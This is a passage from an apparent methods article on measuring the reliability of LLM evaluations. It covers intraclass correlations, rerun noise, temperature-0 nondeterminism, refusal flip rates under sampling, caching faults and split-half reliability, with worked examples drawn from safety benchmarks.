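The paper also gives two incompatible formulas for the uncertainty of an agent's accuracy. One is the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/(nT)), for an accuracy of p on n questions with T trials each. It treats all the answers as independent, as if each one came from a fresh question. For GPT-5 on the 86 questions of GAIA's middle level, where its accuracy was 54.2%, this gives 0.7 percentage points. A later formula keeps the two sources of variance apart, like the earlier one for the average Stroop effect:

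variance of the accuracy = (variance between questions)/n + (variance within questions)/(nT)

This gives a standard error of 4.7 points, about seven times as large, which matches the published confidence interval of 44.9% to 63.5%. This standard error is right for a claim about other questions of the same kind. For a claim about these 86 questions alone, the first term drops out and the standard error is only about 0.3 points, so the binomial figure is wrong for both claims.

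Mustahsan and colleagues also report that the ICC converges after 8 to 16 trials per question on easier tasks and after 32 or more on harder ones, and they suggest setting the number of trials accordingly. Most of this convergence comes from how they estimated the ICC. They used the variance of the questions' average scores as the between-question variance, but averages of a few trials still contain noise, which adds the within-question variance divided by the number of trials per question. The usual ICC estimate subtracts this added variance.

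For GPT-5 on the hardest level, the ICC at 64 trials implies that leftover noise alone should raise the ICC to about 0.69 with two trials and 0.66 with four, close to the reported values of 0.686 and 0.658. The usual estimate would give about the same ICC on average with two trials as with 64, but less precisely. The point at which the ICC converges is therefore a poor guide to how many trials an evaluator needs.

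### When the models are the objects

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) calculated an ICC in which each object of measurement was a model paired with a type of task. DeReLab is a program that generates reasoning puzzles in which later facts can overturn an earlier conclusion. The researchers tested eight models on two types of puzzle, using 20 seeds and 30 conversations per seed. Each seed generates new puzzles, so the ICC measures consistency across sets of questions rather than across reruns of the same set. Across the 16 combinations of model and puzzle type, the ICC was 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.938 to 0.963).

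Unlike the figures for GAIA, this one shows that the test can distinguish between the objects it measures. However, some of the variance comes from the puzzles, because every model scored higher on one type than the other. Calculated separately for each type from the published means and standard deviations, the reliability is about 0.96 for the harder puzzles and 0.89 for the easier ones.

Reliability on the easier puzzles depends heavily on the two weakest models, which scored 67% and 68% while the other six scored between 87% and 93%. Without those two, reliability falls from 0.89 to about 0.31, because the between-model variance shrinks to about a twenty-fifth while the noise decreases by only about a quarter. On the harder puzzles, the same six models still differ enough to give a reliability of about 0.87.

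Sadhu and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect stable properties of the models. That conclusion is reasonable for the panel as a whole, but a single sample of 30 easier conversations would not reliably rank the best six models. The panel is also less varied than its size suggests, since four of the eight models belong to the Gemma 4 family and two to Llama 3.1.

### One model on its own

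Often an evaluator has only one model to describe. Reliability can't be calculated from that model alone, because the numerator of the formula is the variance between models. Suppose the evaluator runs the model on the 200 harmful requests 20 times, and its scores average 13.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much noise, one run would have a reliability of 0.92 in a panel of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.31 if that standard deviation were 1 point. The 20 runs don't show which panel is the right one to use.

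*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same gap for judges. Zhu had one model judge short answers against checklists, and calculated a common measure of internal consistency from its verdicts on 180 answers. The coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. With one judge and one set of instructions, none of the variation in the data comes from the judge alone. Likewise, a coefficient calculated from one model's answers to many prompts may mostly reflect differences among the prompts.

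An evaluator can get around the problem by testing a panel of comparable models alongside the model. This supports the claim that the model's score differs from theirs, but small panels give imprecise results. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, and the reliability of the combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score might therefore be useless for telling such models apart or very good at it. The evaluator also has to decide whether to treat the panel as a sample of models in general or as the only models of interest. Kishore explains this choice for models that serve as judges, and accepts the second option if researchers limit their claims to the models they used.

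An evaluator can instead report the score's error in percentage points, which requires no other models. After 20 runs, the average of 13.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 points either side. A developer with a limit of 15% could conclude that the model meets it on these 200 requests. To extend the claim to other requests of the same kind, the evaluator has to add the variance between prompts, as in the second formula above. The interval then widens to about 3.8 points either side, so the rate could be above the limit.

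Claims about the level of a score also depend more on the judge than claims about ranking do. A judge who counts every borderline answer as compliance may raise all models' scores equally, which leaves their ranking unchanged but can push a model over a limit. Kishore therefore counts such shifts as error when the level of a score matters, but not when only the ranking does.

The evaluator can also study the shape of one model's profile, for instance whether the model flatters users more often than it deceives them in every run. The objects are then the safety measures within that model, and repeated runs show how stable their order is. Other models may share the same stable shape. In Gringras's tests without a scaffold, only 33.8% of answers on the sycophancy benchmark were free of sycophancy, by far the lowest result of the four benchmarks, and no model exceeded 49%. Most of these models'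 profiles would probably have a low point on sycophancy, which may partly reflect the benchmark's difficulty. To claim that a profile is peculiar to one model, the evaluator has to compare it with the average profile of a panel of models.

### From the question to the object

| Question | Object of measurement | What has to vary in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these models complies least often with harmful requests? | Models | Models and runs, with the same prompts for every model |
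| Do the models of different developers differ in general? | Model families | Families, with several models in each |
| Does a change in training lower compliance on average? | None: report the average effect and its standard error | Models, each tested before and after the change |
| Which scaffold or settings make this model safest? | Configurations of one model | Configurations and runs |
| Which prompts most often lead this model to comply? | Prompts | Prompts and runs |
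| Which answers are the most harmful? | Answers | Answers, and judges or wordings of the judge's instructions |
| Is this model's compliance rate below a limit? | None: report the score and its error in points | Runs, and also prompts if the claim extends to new ones |
| Does this model consistently flatter more than it deceives? | Safety measures within one model | Safety measures and runs |
| Is that pattern peculiar to this model? | Profiles of different models | Models, safety measures and runs |

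## Rerunning the same prompts

Most of the questions in the table above require repeated runs. To measure rerun noise, an evaluator has to keep everything the same except the sampling of the answers. For the 200 harmful requests, this means fixing the exact model version, the wording of the requests, the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message), any tools, the temperature, the length limit for answers, and the judge, including its instructions and settings. Lin recommends using a provider's programming interface rather than its chat website. On the website, researchers usually can't choose the version or the temperature, and features such as memory may affect the answers.

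The evaluator then sends every request in a new conversation and repeats the whole set. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the scores vary, or running until the average reaches a precision set in advance. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, for instance, nine runs narrow the 95% confidence interval of the average to about 1 point either side.

To describe a service over several months, the evaluator should spread the runs over that period, with several on each test day, because the provider could change the model a week after an afternoon of nine runs. The evaluator can use the differences between runs on the same day to estimate how much the daily averages should differ by chance. If the standard deviation is again 1.5 points, the averages of five runs on each of two days should differ by more than 1.9 points only about one time in twenty.

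The evaluator stores every answer in full, with the exact prompt, the time, the model version and the number of tokens (words or parts of words). Lin also recommends keeping the raw text from which software extracts a score, so that others can check the extraction. The judge then scores a sample of the stored answers again. Since the text is the same, any change of verdict is judge noise. If 1% of verdicts change when the judge rescores stored answers, but 8% differ between fresh answers to the same requests, most of the variation comes from the model.

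### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling at random, so one run may not be enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers vary.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch, and the order of its additions depends on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user controls. The resulting differences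 are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. When the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. In the calculations that produce a language model's answers, it says, the same batch gives exactly the same result each time.

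Answers can vary even with a fixed seed, because a seed controls only the random choices in sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of graphics processors can also change the answers at temperature 0, even with the same seed. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can avoid most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving software that fixes the order of additions and accepts a seed for each request at temperatures above 0. This mode makes the software about 34% slower on average.

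Identical answers help other researchers check a result, but they hide the variation that users of an ordinary service see. To estimate how often users receive harmful answers, an evaluator should sample many answers at the service's temperature.

Batch size seems to change few refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 in batches of up to 32 requests. Automatic scoring found a changed label for 0.51% of the safety prompts. A manual review of 63 candidate changes found that only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. Correcting for them lowers the rate to about 0.16%, though this correction depends on one reviewer.

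In a larger set of 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also changed more of their decisions. Kadadekar then retested 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study. With standard software, 22 of the labels changed again, but none changed when the software did additions in a fixed order.

### How often refusals change between samples

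Sampling at higher temperatures has a larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers did not all get the same label.

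| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The figures in the last column are higher partly because a model has more chances to depart from its usual decision in 20 answers than in five. If it does so 2% of the time, about 10% of prompts will show a change among five answers and 33% among 20. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of answers per prompt.

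The flip rate also depends on the labels. Many changes were between refusal and partial help. Larsen's average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 gave identical answers with all five seeds for 643 requests, and the judge labeled those answers inconsistently for one request. For Qwen 2.5, this happened with 9 of 154 requests, so at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were judge noise. Larsen had left the judge at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. Changing the judge also changed the flip rate, which rose from 27.3% to 32% for Llama 3.1 8B when the larger Llama 3.1 70B judged its answers.

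These details help explain why Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are much higher than those of Kadadekar, who used automatic rules for most of the scoring. Both studies tested small models, so neither shows how often the largest current models change their decisions.

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Models may have had clearer training on self-harm than on how much of a song or novel they may reproduce. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by searching for keywords, and the category figures do not quite fit the study's overall totals, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact proportions. Still, an evaluation of dangerous assistance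 that leaves out copyright would probably have a lower flip rate than those in the table.

### What three answers per prompt can establish

Larsen also estimated how many answers per prompt an evaluation needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most frequent label among a prompt's 20 answers as correct, then drew smaller samples from those 20 and checked how often their majority label matched it. One answer matched for 92.5% of prompts, three for 95.1%, five for 96.3% and ten for 97.8%. On this basis, Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and ten when the answers come from several temperatures.

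Using all 20 answers gives a 100% match only because the sample is then identical to the standard. A new set of 20 could have a different majority. Suppose a model refuses a request 60% of the time and otherwise complies. If ties are settled by a coin toss, two separate sets of 20 answers would have the same majority label only about 70% of the time.

The percentages also apply to the classification of single prompts, not to the reliability of the model's overall score. In this example, collecting more answers makes it more certain that "refusal" is the majority label, but the model still complies with the request 40% of the time. Replacing answers with majority labels can therefore make a model look safer than it is. If a model has a 10% chance of complying with each request, its expected compliance rate is 10% with one answer per request, but only 2.8% with the majority label from three.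 To estimate how often a model complies, the evaluator should average all the answers.

The overall score can also be much steadier than the labels of individual prompts, because chance changes on different prompts partly cancel out. Larsen's figures give a rough limit on how much the score varies between runs. A single answer differed from the majority label for 7.5% of the 876 requests, or about 66. For each request, the variance of a yes-or-no compliance score cannot exceed the chance that an answer differs from the majority. If the requests vary independently, the number of compliant answers in a run has a variance of at most 66 and a standard deviation of at most about 8, or 0.9 percentage points of the compliance rate. For 200 similar requests, the limit would be 1.9 points. One run of each could be enough to separate two models whose rates differ by 10 points, even though it would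 misclassify many individual prompts.

Even if the majority label is "refusal", a rare compliant answer matters when assessing whether a persistent user can obtain a harmful answer. Neither the average nor the majority label measures this. In 454 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers complied. Larsen calculates that a user would need a median of two attempts to get compliance in those cases.

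### Similar benchmark scores and different failure rates

Repeated answers can also reveal differences between models, although the best-known example has a flaw. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes a test of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories are based on regulations and company policies. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. An answer earned 1 point if it was safe and coherent, half a point if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, and 0 if it was harmful or incoherent. The models then answered the same prompts 100 times, also at temperature 0, and any answer that was not both safe and coherent counted as a failure.

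| Result | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 answers per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Answers without an explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Incoherent answers | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Benchmark score implied by the 100 answers | 0.876 | 0.924 |

So two models with almost the same benchmark score had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.5. The paper presents this as evidence that a few answers per prompt can hide large differences in safety. But extra answers make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the 100 answers gives the scores in the last row, which are well below the published ones.

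Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if all 270 answers in the first part varied independently, the standard error of each score would be less than 0.02, but Gemma's two scores differ by 0.10 and GPT-OSS's by 0.065. Something else must have differed between the two parts, perhaps the scoring or how the answers were generated, so the comparison does not show how much repeating the prompts revealed.

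How Gemma compares with GPT-OSS also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of Gemma's failures were answers without an explicit refusal, a category that, under the judge's instructions, included even safe or academic replies to harmful requests. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were labeled incoherent, which included text cut off mid-sentence. Gemma's failure rate is 4.3 times that of GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, and 11 times if answers without an explicit refusal also count.

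GPT-OSS's failure rate also fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Its harmful and non-refusing answers together made up only 1.7% at temperature 0, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer incoherent answers. An evaluator who looked only at the total failure rate might conclude that a higher temperature made the model less willing to help with harmful requests.

The percentage of prompts with no failures was also lower for all four models in the second part. This would be expected even if nothing else had changed, since at least one failure is more likely in 100 answers than in three.

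### Small changes in procedure

If a rerun changes a setting, even one that seems minor, the effect of that setting can be mixed with rerun noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured several such effects with 440 unsafe requests in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, by training them further on a modest set of ordinary questions and answers with no safety content. This training made the models comply with more unsafe requests.

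When the researchers ran the same models five times at temperature 0.7, scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average compliance rate of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. The largest difference came from the seed used in training, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Two versions of Llama trained the same way on the same data, but with different seeds, complied with 73% and 82% of the requests.

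The difference between the two versions may be a real difference in safety for someone choosing between them, but it is error for someone comparing training methods. A method tested with only one seed could look better or worse by luck. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning also change with the benchmark and the judge.

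Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the formatting of the conversation, the system message and the numerical precision of the weights all changed how often attacks on one model succeeded. Describing a rerun as "same model, same prompts" therefore leaves out settings that can change the result. Evaluators should keep such a setting fixed unless they want to measure its effect, in which case they should vary it deliberately and record the values they used.

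### How reruns go wrong

A technical fault can make a score look perfectly reliable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studies how finely benchmarks with model judges can distinguish AI systems. Each judge was asked to score the same material three times. The requests passed through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to different providers' models, which returned a stored response whenever it received a repeated request. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies, and the judges' noise appeared to be zero.

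Anand discovered the caching because each newly generated response has its own identifier, and the copies shared one. He could not have detected it from the scores alone, since a consistent judge might also return the same short score three times. A tested model can also repeat itself without caching, at least at temperature 0, where Llama 3.1 gave the same answer five times for most of Larsen's requests. Long answers that match exactly at temperature 1 are much stronger evidence of caching.

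Lin distinguishes this response caching from prompt caching, in which a provider saves its processing of the input but still generates a new answer. Prompt caching doesn't harm a rerun. Lin suggests switching response caching off or adding a unique code to each prompt. Switching it off seems preferable, because a code changes the prompt slightly.

Empty answers cause a different error. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which uses up part of the token limit. Anand had set a limit just large enough for a score, so some judges returned nothing and silently dropped out of the panel. If the same happens to the model under test, a scoring rule that looks for harmful content may count the empty answer as a refusal. Network errors can have the same effect. If a tenth of requests fail this way, a true compliance rate of 15% appears as 13.5%. Rerunning with the same limit may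 reproduce the error.

Leaving out the empty answers can also distort the score, because requests that call for long reasoning are more likely to reach the limit. It is safer to rerun the failed requests with a higher limit, apply that limit to the whole evaluation, and report how many requests still failed.

Unannounced updates are harder to detect. Lin cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that performance differed substantially between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. An evaluator can check for such changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. If the score shifts, the evaluator can rescore old answers with the current judge to see whether the judge, rather than the model, has changed.

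| Fault | Effect on the results | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Response caching | Noise appears to be zero or very low | Repeated response identifiers; identical long answers at high temperature |
| Silent model update | A change in the model looks like rerun noise | Scores differ more between days than within a day, while old answers still get the same verdicts |
| Changed judge | Scores shift although the model is the same | The judge gives stored answers new verdicts |
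| Empty answers | Compliance looks too low if they count as refusals | Answers with no text; token counts at the limit |
| Failed requests | Compliance looks too low if they count as refusals | Error messages; fewer stored answers than requests |
| Shared conversation history | Earlier answers influence later ones | The input's token count grows from one request to the next |

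## Calculating reliability from the reruns

The scores from the reruns form a table with a row for each model and a column for each run. In this example, five models take the same evaluation twice, and each score is the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| E | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The calculation uses two quantities from an analysis of variance. The first, the between-model mean square, measures how far the models' averages lie from the overall average of 7. The distances are −4, −2, 1, 6 and −1, and their squares sum to 58. Multiplying 58 by the number of runs (2) and dividing by one less than the number of models (5 − 1 = 4) gives 29.

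The error mean square measures the variation that remains after removing differences between models and between runs. Both runs average 7, so there is no difference between runs to remove. Model B's score did not change. The other four models' scores each moved by 2 points, so each of those eight scores lies 1 point from its model's average. The squares of these distances add up to 8, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of models, times one less than the number of runs) gives an error mean square of 2.

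The error mean square is an estimate of the rerun noise. The between-model mean square contains noise too, so the estimated between-model variance is (29 − 2)/2, or 13.5. The reliability is then 13.5/(13.5 + 2), or 0.87. With k runs, the same calculation in one step is

ICC(3,1) = (between-model mean square − error mean square) / (between-model mean square + (k − 1) × error mean square) = 27/31 = 0.87

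### Three forms of the ICC

The name ICC(3,1) uses notation that Shrout and Fleiss introduced in 1979. The first number identifies the statistical model, and the second shows whether the result is the reliability of a single run or of an average of several. The three single-run forms differ in how they treat a shift that affects every AI model in a run.

ICC(1,1) counts all variation within a model as noise, without separating out such a shift. ICC(2,1) estimates the shift separately and counts it as error, so it measures absolute agreement, or whether the models get the same scores again. ICC(3,1) also estimates the shift but excludes it from the error, so it measures consistency, or whether the differences between the models' scores stay the same.

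Suppose the evaluator replaced the judge before the second run, and the new judge added 3 points to every model's score. The between-model and error mean squares would stay at 29 and 2, but the runs would now average 7 and 10.

| Form | Original scores | 3 points added to run 2 | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | 0.90 | 0.65 | Runs of different models have nothing in common |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.89 | 0.69 | Runs share a judge or date, and the level of the score matters |
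| ICC(3,1) | 0.87 | 0.87 | Runs share a judge or date, and only the ranking matters |

In an ordinary rerun, the run number is often just a label, so model A's first run is no more related to model B's first run than to model B's second. The exception is when the two first runs share a judge, a date or a software version. ICC(1,1) suits runs with no such link. It also suits incomplete designs, and *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* uses it because not every listener rated every recording.

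Elliott and colleagues chose ICC(3,1) for their brain scans because people get used to the pictures, which can change everyone's response in the second session. Language models with fixed weights do not get used to prompts, so if all their scores rise together in a rerun, something in the procedure has probably changed. An evaluator who reports only ICC(3,1) would miss this, because that statistic ignores shifts shared by all the models.

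Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which form of the ICC suits a retest. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three. If the values are nearly equal, there is no sign of a shift and ICC(1,1) is enough. If consistency, ICC(3,1), is clearly higher than absolute agreement, ICC(2,1), a shift is likely, and they recommend reporting both. An F-test can confirm the shift. In the example with the new judge, the mean square between runs is 22.5, which is 11.25 times the error mean square. That ratio exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.7.

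The ICC for consistency can be much higher than the ICC for absolute agreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares four model judges with human experts who rated the same replies to 1,000 mental-health conversations. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ICC for empathy was 0.84 for consistency but 0.29 for absolute agreement, because GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale. GPT-4o might therefore help to rank models by empathy, but not to decide whether a model reaches a required rating.

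Researchers should print the formula for an intraclass correlation (ICC) as well as its label. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) reports ICC(3,1), but its formula counts all the variation within each object as error, which is ICC(1,1) in Shrout and Fleiss's labels. The paper also rejects ordinary correlations because they don't measure absolute agreement, but ICC(3,1) doesn't measure it either.

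### One run or the average of several

If the evaluator publishes the average of both runs, the relevant figure is the reliability of that average. For the five models, ICC(3,2) is (29 − 2)/29, or 0.93. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value from the single-run figure of 0.87. The single-run figure applies if future models will get only one run.

Whether reliability is calculated for a single run or for an average of several can change the verdict on a measure. Krzemińska and colleagues had three models assess callers' emotions and behaviour in 552 segments of call-centre conversations, four times each, with the segments as the objects of measurement. For one group of 11 measures, the mean reliability of Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.57 for a single run and 0.83 for the average of four. They consider the single-run figure the right one for software that reacts during a call, because such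 software has no time to average several answers. Of the 213 measures, 31 met the study's criteria.

The gap is larger still for some human judges. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions, and the reliability was 0.20 for one expert but 0.79 for the average of 15. Each session had only 8 to 10 raters, however, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.69 for the average of nine.

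GPT-5.5 rated the same sessions three times, with a single-run reliability of 0.85. That figure measures how well the model agrees with itself, while the experts' figure measures how well different people agree with each other, so the comparison does not show that GPT-5.5 is a better judge. A fair comparison would have the same expert rate each session twice, or several different models rate each session once.

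### The effect of the panel and its size

Model D has by far the highest rate of unsafe answers in the example. Without it, the between-model mean square falls from 29 to 8.67, while the error mean square hardly changes, from 2 to 1.83. ICC(3,1) drops from 0.87 to 0.65 (6.83/10.5). As with the easier DeReLab puzzles, the remaining models' true scores are closer together, so the same noise makes up a larger share of the variance. Reports of an ICC should therefore describe the panel, including the range of the scores.

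Even with all five models, the reliability estimate is very uncertain. To calculate a 95% confidence interval, we start with the ratio of the two mean squares, 29/2 or 14.5. Each mean square has four degrees of freedom, so the F distribution gives a factor of 9.6. Dividing 14.5 by 9.6 gives a lower limit of 1.51, and multiplying gives an upper limit of 139. Converting each limit F to a reliability with (F − 1)/(F + 1) gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.99, so the evaluation could be anywhere from almost useless to nearly perfect for ranking such models.

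Without model D, the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.97. Estimates are negative when the models' averages differ less than expected from noise alone, but the true reliability cannot be negative under this statistical model. If 30 models produced the same two mean squares as the original five, the interval would shrink to about 0.75 to 0.94.

The interval assumes that the panel is a random sample of models with normally distributed true scores. It does not account for error from choosing an unsuitable panel.

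### The standard error of measurement

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how far the model's score could be from its true value. The typical distance is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability).

For the five models, the estimated variance of the scores is 13.5 + 2, or 15.5, so the standard deviation is 3.94 points. Multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 − 0.87) gives a standard error of 1.41 points, which is also the square root of the error mean square. Removing model D lowers the ICC from 0.87 to 0.65 but lowers the standard error only slightly, to 1.35 points.

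Suppose the developer of model C will release it only if its rate of unsafe answers is below 10%. Its two runs average 8%, and the standard error of that average is 1.41/√2, or 1.0 point. Because the noise estimate has only four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual two, from 5.2% to 10.8%. Two runs are therefore not enough to show that the model meets the limit, even on these prompts, and the developer could not have learned this from either ICC.

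The panel is still useful for estimating the noise. The interval would extend 12.7 points either side if it were based on model C's two runs alone, because variability is hard to estimate from two scores. Pooling the score changes of all five models narrows it to 2.8 points, but pooling works only if the models are about equally noisy. If the developer has many runs of model C, it should use the variation in those scores instead.

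If the level of the score matters, the error should also include any shift between runs. In the example with the new judge, the estimated variance between runs is (22.5 − 2)/5, or 4.1. Adding this to the error variance of 2 raises the standard error for one run from 1.4 to 2.5 points.

The error in points also shows changes that a high ICC can hide. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), DeepSeek scored the same short answers repeatedly, and its averaged scores had an ICC of 0.992. Yet the scores from two runs matched exactly only 72% of the time. The average change was only 0.099 points, but it could matter to someone just below a pass mark.

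### Calculating split-run reliability

With more than two runs, an evaluator can estimate the reliability of their average by splitting them. For a panel with ten runs of each model, the steps are:

1. Divide each model's runs at random into two sets of five.
2. Average the scores in each set, which gives two scores per model.
3. Correlate the two scores across the models.
4. Repeat with many new random splits and average the correlations.
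5. Apply the Spearman-Brown formula to that average, since each half contains only five of the ten runs.

The result from a single split depends partly on which runs happen to fall in each half. Ten runs can be split into two sets of five in 126 ways, and averaging over many of these splits reduces the effect of chance. The five-model example has only two runs, so only one split is possible. The two runs correlate at 0.87, which the correction raises to 0.93, the same value as ICC(3,2).

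Extra splits reuse the same answers, so even 200 of them do not make up for having only five models in the panel. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator can draw models from the panel at random with replacement, repeat the whole calculation for each new panel, and see how much the result varies.

Splitting the runs tests only whether scores repeat on the same prompts. If the evaluator splits the prompts instead, the two halves contain different prompts, so the result also reflects how much scores depend on the choice of prompts.

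Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used random splits in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of how irrelevant text affects a model's answers. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. Overall accuracy usually changed little, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. They used the split-half calculation to test whether the changes on individual questions were repeatable or sampling noise.

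Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. The researchers split both sets of answers in half, used each half to calculate the change on every question, and correlated the two lists of changes. Over 200 random splits, the correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. The Spearman-Brown formula, which corrects for using only half the answers, raises these averages to about 0.84 and 0.67.

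So the changes were partly repeatable, but much more so for some models than others. On HLE the uncorrected correlation ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.77 for Mistral Large 3. The objects of measurement are the questions, as with the ICCs for GAIA, so these correlations do not show how reliably the benchmark would rank the eight models by their sensitivity to irrelevant text.

On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between different models' changes averaged 0.00. Zhang and colleagues also used the reliabilities to check whether noise had hidden a real correlation. Every model had a corrected reliability of at least 0.75 on that benchmark, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The irrelevant text therefore affected different questions in different models.

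Splitting the answers also prevents exaggeration when an evaluator picks out the worst cases. On the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.5 lost the most accuracy, the average loss was 20.6 points when the same answers were used to select the questions and measure the loss, but 12.0 points when half the answers were used to select the questions and the other half to measure the loss. The first figure was higher because some of the questions had been selected partly by chance. A list of the prompts that most often lead a model to comply with harmful requests needs the same split.

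### Comparing profiles

A profile can look stable for a reason unrelated to the particular model. Suppose model A's rates of unsafe behaviour on four measures are 2, 10, 40 and 70% in one run and 4, 8, 42 and 69% in the next. The two profiles correlate at 0.998.

But if the panel averages 3, 9, 41 and 70% in both runs, every model probably scores low on the first two measures and high on the last two. Model A's first profile correlates even more closely with the panel's average (0.9995) than with its own second profile. The raw correlation shows only that all the models score higher on some measures than on others.

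Centring the profile on the panel means subtracting the panel's average on each measure. Model A's deviations are then −1, +1, −1 and 0 in the first run and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in the second, and they correlate at about −0.90. With only four measures and deviations of at most 1 point, a correlation this large can easily arise by chance, so the data give no evidence that the model's profile reversed or that model A has a pattern peculiar to it.

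The evaluator should subtract the panel's average in each run from the models' scores in that run. This removes shifts that affect all the models. Subtracting one noisy average from both runs would add the same error to both sets of deviations and make them look more alike. If some measures vary much more between models than others, the evaluator can also divide each deviation by the panel's standard deviation on that measure, so that one measure doesn't dominate the correlation.

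Centring was less necessary for the changes Zhang and colleagues measured. Different models' changes were uncorrelated on MMLU-Pro, so a shared pattern could not have produced the high correlations within each model.

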